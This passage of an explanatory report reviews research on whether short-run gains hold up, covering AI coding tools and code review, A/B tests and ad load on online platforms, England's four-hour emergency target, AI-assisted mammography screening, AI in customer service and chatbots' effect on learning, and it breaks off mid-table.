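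The extra apps may be worse, or users may have too little time and attention to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because better testing would help if the apps are poor, but not if users can't find the good ones. Demirer and colleagues argue from the figures that consumers can have gained little. That seems too strong, because ratings and downloads don't measure how much an app is worth to its users, and three months is a short time to build an audience. The figures also exclude improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for their own use.

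### How long the gain lasts

Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in commits from supervised agents did not fade within 30 weeks. The agents raised commits by 115% in the first ten weeks, when many people were experimenting, by 90% in the next ten and by 109% in the ten after that.

The gain was much shorter-lived in *Speed at the Cost of Quality?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared 806 GitHub projects whose developers had saved a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. In the first month after adoption, developers added 281% more lines of code and made 55% more commits than expected. In the second month, they added 48% more lines and made 14.5% more commits than expected. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain.

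That is a fade-out but not a reversal, because output returned to roughly the level it would have had without Cursor. One possible cause is technical debt. He and colleagues estimated how the complexity of a project's code, and the number of warnings from software that scans it for likely problems, affect the number of lines added in the following month. By their coefficients, the average rise in complexity that they found after adoption, about 42%, would cut the next month's lines by roughly 22%. The average rise in warnings, about 30%, would cut them by roughly 14%. (The two effects overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The paper's text also gives a larger effect, a 64.5% fall when complexity doubles, but its own coefficient implies 39%.)

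Those losses are substantial, but they can't fully explain why Cursor's benefit faded. He et al. calculate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the benefit, which they consider unlikely.

They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, a sign of active use, so the tool may have continued to raise output for those who kept using it. The overall result is still disappointing for a manager who has paid for a year's licences, but this pattern suggests that training or a better tool might help more than cleaning up the code.

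The studies also used different comparisons. Many of the projects without Cursor probably had other AI tools, so He and colleagues measured what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with developers a year earlier, most of whom had older tools or none. Their data also extended later, and the gain among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, three months after the Cursor data ended.

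At one company, the gain from AI grew for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, and he chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

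The announcement changed little. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use, doubling only after about nine months. Across the company, pull requests reached about double their earlier level in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

The extra pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that people didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, though such a target encourages it. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The count seems to have remained a good measure of coding activity after it became a target. The study didn't measure anything after the pull request, so it can't show whether customers got twice as much useful software or whether the gain shrank before reaching them.

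The reason the gain grew is also unclear. In their study of the company, He and colleagues link the growth to accumulated use, which suggests that developers learned to work with the tools. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth in their data to better models, because the gain from autocomplete didn't grow while its model stayed the same. Developers at the company gained experience as better models arrived, and the company's records don't show who used which model. A four-week trial will understate what a tool can do if practice matters most, but if better models matter most, waiting for the next one may achieve as much as months of practice with the current one.

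### The condition of the code

Short trials can also miss damage to the code. In the Cursor study, warnings and complexity stayed higher after the burst of output passed, but the size of the increase depends on the statistical method. The method preferred by He and colleagues predicts what would have happened without Cursor, using data from projects that didn't use it and from the earlier months of projects that later adopted it. They also tried an older method, which can mislead when effects change over time, and a third that analyses each month's adopters separately.

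| Average change after adopting Cursor | Preferred method | Older method | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |

The paper's discussion also gives a 25.1% rise in complexity, which doesn't exactly match any of these estimates. The third method has less statistical power because many of the monthly groups are small, so its results don't show that the code was unharmed. But they make the harm much less certain than the initial rise in output, which appears with all three methods. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results.

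Much of the increase also comes from having more code. A project that doubles in size will usually have more warnings even if the new code is as good as the old. After adjusting for project size and growth rate, the researchers found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure is the better estimate of how AI changes the code itself. The larger total still matters to maintainers, who have to deal with all the warnings and complexity in a project.

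The warnings also differ in seriousness. In a sample from the projects that adopted Cursor, new warnings about naming rose from 12 a month per project to 33. Security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 and warnings about likely logic errors from 7.6 to 9.7, while warnings about misusing other software's functions fell. The researchers used whatever data was easy to get for this sample and had no comparison group, so it gives only a rough idea of the mix.

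Other research on maintenance is just as divided. The study of the company by He and colleagues cites work which found that AI-written code introduces technical debt, that developers rewrite agents' code more often, and that the extra output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. It also cites a controlled experiment in which programmers who later had to extend code written with AI were at no measurable disadvantage. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that AI generally makes software unmaintainable, or that the extra code takes no effort to maintain.

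### The review bottleneck

Extra code is likely to pile up at review, as in the earlier example with a single reviewer. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment.

The company had therefore relieved its bottleneck partly by checking less, or at least differently. Its official measure showed the increase in merged pull requests but not the change in how they were reviewed.

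Even so, the researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in the rate of fixes after merging. This suggests that the company was not merging large numbers of changes with serious, obvious faults, since engineers would have had to undo changes that broke its product. The changes had also grown larger, so a steady rate per pull request implies fewer reversals per line of code.

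Even if the share of changes that engineers reverse stays the same, merging more changes leads to more reversals. If engineers reverse 2% of changes, they reverse 20 a month when they merge 1,000 and 40 when they merge 2,000. Someone has to deal with the extra 20, and customers may notice them too.

Reversals also depend on people finding the fault. Developers usually work around needlessly complicated code, and they may repair an old mistake as part of a new feature without recording it as a fix. Security holes can go unnoticed for years. Changes merged in the spring of 2026, when output was highest, had only weeks to cause problems before the data ended.

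The share of pull requests that developers merge is an even weaker guide to quality, because merging is the reviewer's own decision. The share can stay the same because the code is as good as before, or because the code has got worse and reviewers have become less strict. To tell these apart, the company could ask experienced engineers to closely review a random sample of merged changes from before and after the announcement, without telling them which period each change came from.

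### Older tools and current ones

The newest models in these studies came out in February 2026, and most of the data are older. Estimates of speed have become outdated fastest. Among METR's returning programmers, the result moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, although both trials were small and the second has serious selection problems. The 19% slowdown is not a sound basis for predicting what a current agent will do.

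The fade-out seen with Cursor may also be specific to its time and setting. Volunteers on open-source projects can stop using a tool whenever it frustrates them, whereas a company can pay for training and require regular use. The rises in warnings and complexity were slightly smaller among projects that adopted Cursor after it gained an agent, but He and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to better models or a different mix of projects.

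Attenuation is likely to last longer, because Demirer and colleagues found it with every kind of tool they studied, and some of its causes, such as reviewers' limited hours and users' limited attention, don't depend on how well AI writes code. But the amount of attenuation can change as tools take over later stages, as agents already have with pull requests. If automated reviewers become as good as experienced engineers, the review bottleneck could largely disappear. The company's steady reversal rate is consistent with automated review becoming that good, but the study didn't test whether its automated reviewers caught the same mistakes as people.

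Newer tools don't remove differences between projects either. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain was mostly in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. A bank that mostly maintains twenty-year-old programs should expect much less than a doubling, even if it buys the same tools.

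## How often do short-run gains on online platforms reverse later?

Short-run gains on online platforms seem to reverse only rarely. People who run experiments at large platforms say changes that raise use in the first week or two usually still raise it months later, though often by a different amount. The known exceptions cluster in a few kinds of change, mostly ones that bring in more clicks or money by giving users something worse.

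### Short tests and distant goals

Platforms offer the best evidence on this question because they test so many changes on randomly chosen users. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product, leaves others with the old one and compares what the two groups do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

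Many of these tests tune ranking systems, which choose what each person sees first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a system usually relies on predictions of whether a user will click on an item, like it or comment on it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals. Platforms call these actions engagement. Engagement is a proxy, because the companies want people to keep coming back, which is called retention.

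The tests are much shorter than the period the companies care about. Most last between three days and three months, and researchers from 13 organisations wrote in 2019 that most tests in the industry ran for two weeks or less. But managers track results by the quarter or the year. Sigerson and colleagues say a typical task is to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

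Ranking feeds by predicted engagement, rather than showing posts chronologically, increased use of the platforms, and that early gain has lasted for years. Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, and over the next three months those users' average time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and researchers reported in 2022 that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Predicted engagement doesn't explain all of the difference, because the ranked feeds also used measures of quality.

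### How often the early answer holds

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities for a day to agree on what the industry knows about long-run effects. Most didn't consider reversals a common problem. They also thought published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a result that stays the same.

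Microsoft researchers had similarly reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. This is a demanding definition of a reversal, since it excludes gains that turned into losses too small to distinguish from chance.

Netflix has published a more systematic check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covers 200 tests of its personalisation algorithms and 1,098 new versions. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the 63-day average, a method called a surrogate index. They then checked whether this prediction led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or no clear effect) as the full 63 days of data. The two conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, and no version that did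 significant harm over 63 days would have passed the 14-day test.

The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the new versions had no significant effect over 63 days. Always predicting "no clear effect" would therefore have been right 79% of the time. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The early reading found no clear effect in 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the 63-day reading, so the two could have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

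Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the early reading, 79% also showed a significant gain at two months. Netflix would have launched only 65% of all the versions with a significant gain at two months. Its early mistakes would therefore have been to miss gains, or to launch changes whose benefit was no longer clear at two months.

Shorter tests may be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the gains. The company would need about 50% more tests to find as many good ideas, and it can run up to four times as many if each takes two weeks instead of two months. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably better, provided that extra tests cost little and the ideas stay as good.

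The study is much weaker evidence about slow reversals, because the 63-day figure is an average that includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises viewing by 3% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.5% for the next seven. The average over the nine weeks is a gain of about 0.3%, so the 14-day and 63-day figures could both show a gain even though the change has been reducing viewing since the third week.

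Effects change in size much more often than in direction. When Pinterest introduced badges, small markers that tell users there is something new to see, its daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew during a test of more than four months.

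Effects on the number of daily users can take especially long to develop. Workshop participants estimated that the effect of a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, the effect reaches 15% of its final size after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A two-week test would then show the right direction but greatly understate the effect's size.

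### Where the direction changes

According to the workshop, early and late effects are more likely to point in opposite directions when a platform changes the quality of its content, when a game's developer pushes hard for revenue, and in some pricing tests.

The best-documented reversals involve content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking system with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push poor content down. The terms that mattered most targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the early figure from an internal Facebook document and the later result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't say how large the later drop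 in activity was.

Short-run losses can also reverse. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users without the change. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.

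Only dropping the quality terms produced a gain that later turned into a loss. In the video and notification cases, an early loss turned into a gain. A company that relied on tests of two or three weeks could still have made the wrong choice every time, by dropping the quality terms, promoting the tabloid videos and sending every notification.

An experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, helps explain how an early gain can mislead. Researchers deliberately gave some users less relevant results. These users worked harder at rephrasing their searches to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Suppose someone visits 10 times a month and makes 1.5 searches each time, or 15 in all. Worse results push this up to 1.8 searches a visit, or 18 in all. If the person later cuts back to 8 visits, the total falls to 14.4. A manager who counts searches would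 see a 20% gain at first and later a total 4% below the original, even though visits never rose.

Quality and predicted engagement often conflict. Many of the experts Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that content with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were more likely to consider a post "bad for the world" if it had a very wide reach, especially if it was in the top 1–2%. This resembles the heavy-tailed case, in which a proxy works reasonably well for most options but poorly for the highest scorers.

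People click on a headline at once but may take months to decide that a site isn't worth visiting, so a short test counts the clicks but ends before that decision. Ranking doesn't have to lower quality, though. When Facebook moved users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, because the ranking formula had included measures of quality.

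The evidence on games and prices is weaker. Participants described games that raised revenue in the short run but lost players. Sigerson and colleagues cite no public figures for this.

Airbnb found that short pricing tests can get the direction of an effect wrong because of "lead days", the days between a booking and the stay. For example, a new rule might give larger discounts to people who book early. Bookings would jump in the first weeks of a test, but some of those rooms would have sold at a higher price after the test ended. This can happen without anyone losing trust in the company.

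### When more advertising stops paying

A free service can usually raise its margin quickly by showing more ads, since each one brings in money and costs little to show. It loses revenue later if people start to ignore the ads or use the service less.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how people's habits change on Google's search pages. Users who see poor ads become less likely to click on later ones (ads blindness), while those who see good ads become more likely to click (ads sightedness).

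Seasonal effects and other changes to the site can hide a small shift in users' habits, so running a test for longer isn't enough to measure one. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore ended their tests with a period in which both groups got the same treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared long-term users of a new version with people who got it for only a day. Across ten changes, users' willingness to click shifted and gradually levelled off. The studies usually lasted about three months.

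Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. They worked on Google's search ads, so they were unlikely to be biased against advertising.

The American music service Pandora ran a longer test, which Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of ads. The heaviest schedule delivered 5.0 ads an hour, the usual one 3.6 and the lightest 2.7. In the final month, people on the heaviest schedule listened for 2.9% fewer hours than those on the usual one, and people on the lightest listened for 1.8% more.

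A 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2% at the start of the experiment and by 0.7% at the end. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and Sigerson and colleagues note that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment with over seven million Pandora users, in which listening also took more than a year to settle.

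Most of the loss came from people using Pandora on fewer days (42%) or not listening at all in the final month (40%), and about 18% came from fewer hours on the days people used it. This may be why the effect took so long to appear, since people need time to notice a few extra ads and change a habit.

Pandora couldn't have learned the size of the effect from its ordinary records. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. When Goli and colleagues analysed only the listeners on the usual schedule, as a company without an experiment would have to, they got 3.5%. Adding statistical controls made the estimate worse, at 6.3%. One problem is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same message, so people who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them. Their long listening lowers their ads per hour, but in the records it looks as though hearing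 fewer ads made them listen longer.

At Pandora, more ads reduced listening in both the first month and the last, so the effect changed in size but not direction. But extra ads bring in revenue immediately, while the loss from reduced listening grows over time, so the net effect on profit can reverse even if the gain remains a gain and the loss remains a loss.

Suppose a service is considering adding up to five ads an hour (these figures are invented). The first brings in $6,000 a month, the second $5,000, and so on down to $2,000 for the fifth, because advertisers pay less when there are more slots to fill. In a two-month test, each extra ad loses the service $1,500 a month because people listen less. After a year, that loss has tripled to $4,500 a month.

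| Extra ads an hour | Extra revenue before losses | Net gain in the test | Net gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $11,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $10,500 | $1,500 |
| 4 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $12,500 | −$2,500 |

Based on the test, a company would add five extra ads, but five lose money after a year and two would have been best. A cautious company that added only one would have been right on either set of figures. The error does most damage to a company that maximises profit, because such a company keeps adding ads until the last one barely makes money, and at that point a small mistake in estimating the loss can change the decision.

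Pandora may have been a long way from that point. Adding one ad an hour raised the number of ads per hour by about 28% and cut listening hours by about 2%, so each listener still heard about 25% more ads in total. Advertising revenue would have fallen only if the average price of an ad had dropped by more than about 20%. Heavier ad schedules also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the company should do.

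The effect of advertising on use doesn't always grow over time. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension hid 82% of the ads they would have seen. Their active time rose by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect on overall use was no larger after 19 weeks.

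Nineteen weeks could be too short, since Pandora's listeners took a year to adjust. But *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a nine-year experiment in which some Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite its estimate that a 10% increase in ads reduces time on Facebook by about 0.9%, which is close to their own result. So a six-week test on Facebook seems to have captured most of the effect.

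### How far to trust the finding

The claim that reversals are rare is mostly expert opinion, since the workshop didn't count them. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Many of the participants also work for platforms, which have an interest in believing that their short tests are reliable. This is a reason to be cautious about what the participants say, but not to dismiss it. They have seen far more results than outsiders, describe several cases in which short tests failed, and argue for more long experiments, which are expensive.

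Selection bias is a more serious problem, because teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, good or bad, and tend to reserve long tests for the most important changes. Few obvious failures are therefore tested long enough to show their later effects. But the effects of major changes may be more likely to reverse than those of small ones, so the sample could either overstate or understate how often reversals happen.

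There is another gap in the evidence after a change launches to everyone, because no comparison group remains unless the company keeps some users on the old version. Without that group, a slow loss of users could be mistaken for a seasonal dip or the effect of a competitor. The Netflix study can't fill this gap because it ends at two months, and a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared somewhere between one month and two years, could come later.

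Reversals can be more common among launched changes than among all tests, because companies launch only the changes that look good. Suppose that out of 1,000 tests, 100 find a lasting gain, 10 find a gain that will later reverse, and the rest find nothing worth launching. Reversals make up 1% of the tests, but the company launches 110 changes, and about 9% of those will do harm. That share will rise if the team sees that lower quality brings quick gains and looks for more changes of that kind.

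Tests on users also leave out how publishers respond, so a change can do more harm after launch than even a two-year test would show. Few publishers will change what they write if a platform promotes clickbait to 1% of its users, but many will produce more clickbait if the platform promotes it to everyone. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a large share of the most popular pages and groups for American Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost content that had already attracted high engagement.

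### Use and what users want

Even if a company could perfectly predict how much people will use its service in two years, it would still be predicting a proxy, because people may use a service a lot without thinking it shows them what they want.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

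Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments show that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed does, but total time doesn't measure this difference between users' ratings of political posts and of posts overall.

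The study measured effects at a single moment, so it can't show whether they last. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found that the platforms' ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other political side.

What people say they want is a proxy too. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the posts each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, mostly because it left out posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

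Hours of use can also be a poor guide to how much people value a service. In the nine-year Facebook experiment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a while, using a method that rewarded honest answers. The ads had reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but among 53,083 users, those without ads didn't value it significantly more than those with them. One explanation the researchers offer is that people mind the ads very little. Anyone judging users' welfare by hours of use would have concluded that the ads made them worse off.

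## What happened to patients, learners, customers and workers when work was made faster?

Faster work has kept some patients alive and left some students and programmers knowing less. The outcome depends largely on whether waiting itself does harm, whether anyone checks quality separately from speed, whether people still need the skill that a machine takes over, and who has to deal with problems that appear later. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women to a company's claims about its own product.

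### When waiting does the harm

From 2004, England's health service required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a share it lowered to 95% in 2010. The policy put hospitals under heavy pressure to meet a speed target, though it didn't involve AI. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Managers risked losing their jobs if their hospitals kept missing the target. Many departments had software that changed the colour of a patient's name on the screen as the limit approached.

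Some hospitals gamed this four-hour target by keeping patients waiting in ambulances or on stretchers in hallways, but the target seems to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and linked them to death records. The researchers had no comparison group, because the target covered every public hospital and nobody had collected systematic figures on waits before 2004. Instead, they used a spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers who left within 3 hours or after 6 hours 40 minutes, whom the deadline probably didn't affect, and used it to estimate when everyone else would have left without a deadline.

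Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients leave in the last hour before the limit but the curve predicts only 70. Staff must have hurried the other 30. If patients who normally leave in that hour have a 2% risk of death and those who normally stay longer have a 4% risk, we would expect 2.6 deaths among the 100. If an average of 2.2 die instead, the limit has prevented 0.4 deaths.

By this method, the deadline shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes and cut their 30-day death rate by 0.4 percentage points, a relative fall of 14%. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) also report 21 minutes and 14% in the journal version.

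The target reduced deaths within a year by only 3%, but far more patients die within a year than within a month, so the same number of lives saved is a smaller share of all deaths. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, puts the one-year risk of death at 8.7% with the target and 9% without it. So most of the patients who survived the first month because of the target were probably still alive a year later. The institute, where Hoe and Stoye worked, estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

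The deadline also distorted medical decisions. It raised the share of affected patients whom doctors admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. These extra admissions brought no clear increase in procedures or nights in hospital, so many were probably made just to meet the deadline. The government still paid for them, and the cost of affected patients' care rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues estimate that each extra year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the range that British officials usually accept. Someone who judged the policy only by this gaming might have scrapped it, even though it did more good than harm.

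Shorter waits explain the lives saved better than the extra admissions do. Across 36 types of illness and injury, the most serious had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than those for other conditions. When wards were crowded, the deadline led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives as at other times. The risk of death fell most for patients with conditions such as blood poisoning and strokes, which doctors already knew to treat quickly. Almost half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, and patients received as many treatments in the emergency department as before.

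These results assume that the patients whom staff hurried were similar to those who stayed past the limit. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low, if anything. The estimate also leaves out part of the policy's effect, because hospitals had already reorganised their staff and software around the target. Since the clock started when a patient entered the department, the data can't show harm to people who waited outside in an ambulance.

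Other research also links long waits to deaths. *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (Medical Xpress, 2022) describes a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) points to similar findings from Canada. Sicker patients or badly run hospitals could partly explain these links, but Gruber and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a method that depends less on comparing hospitals.

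A crude measure could work here because delay was one cause of patients' deaths. Delay does less harm at most support desks, where a customer with a broken printer would usually prefer a correct answer in an hour to a wrong one in a minute.

### When someone also checks quality

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, an AI system sent most X-rays to one radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. The 44% doesn't measure hours saved, because some readings take longer than others.

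Fewer readings could have meant more missed cancers, so the researchers checked for this separately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes their first safety analysis, which covered 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the aim at that stage was to check that detection hadn't dropped.

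The main test was whether interval cancers increased, and it took much longer. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. An increase would suggest that the faster process was missing tumours that mattered.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The study ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

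Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Across the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about 75 more cancers in total. Yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they didn't need. The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

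MASAI is the strongest study of faster work discussed here because it assigned participants at random, but it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. AJMC (2026), an American medical publication, notes that the trial also covered only one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

Customer service has no trial of this size, but one study closely resembles the invented support desk. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. The company gave them an AI system that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved an average of 15% more issues an hour, a measure closer to the goal than a count of closed tickets.

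Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, although their satisfaction scores hardly changed. An earlier version of the study also found that fewer agents quit, particularly among newer ones.

The company gave agents the system at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This design is weaker than random assignment, because managers may have started with the teams most likely to benefit. The finding on resignations is weaker still, because the researchers could not compare the same agent's resignations before and after the change, as they could with speed. The study also covers only one company and an early AI system that left people in charge of every reply.

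The Swedish payments company Klarna went further and let AI deal with customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said customers now resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as with human agents, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

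In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant.

The public evidence can't establish that this was a clear reversal, though many commentators treat it as one. Klarna chose which figures to publish and had no comparison group. If the assistant took mostly simple questions, for example, the fall from 11 minutes to 2 overstates how much faster it was at the same work. Repeat contacts are a sensible check on quality, but they also fall when frustrated customers give up. Siemiatkowski's later statement is some evidence that quality dropped, because it went against the company's earlier publicity, but he gave no figures on how far it dropped or for whom.

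### When people still need the skill

Speed can also cause harm later if people stop practising a skill they will need. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with their usual books and notes. Others used either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

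Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor version, which gave hints, scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints removed most of the harm but produced no clear gain in learning. A school that judged the ordinary chatbot by practice scores would have adopted it and lowered its students' exam results.

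The researchers assigned classes at random, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the result. But the exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. Students might also learn to use a chatbot better over a school year.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among 52 working software engineers, most of them junior. They knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

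Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the group using the AI assistant finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

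Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
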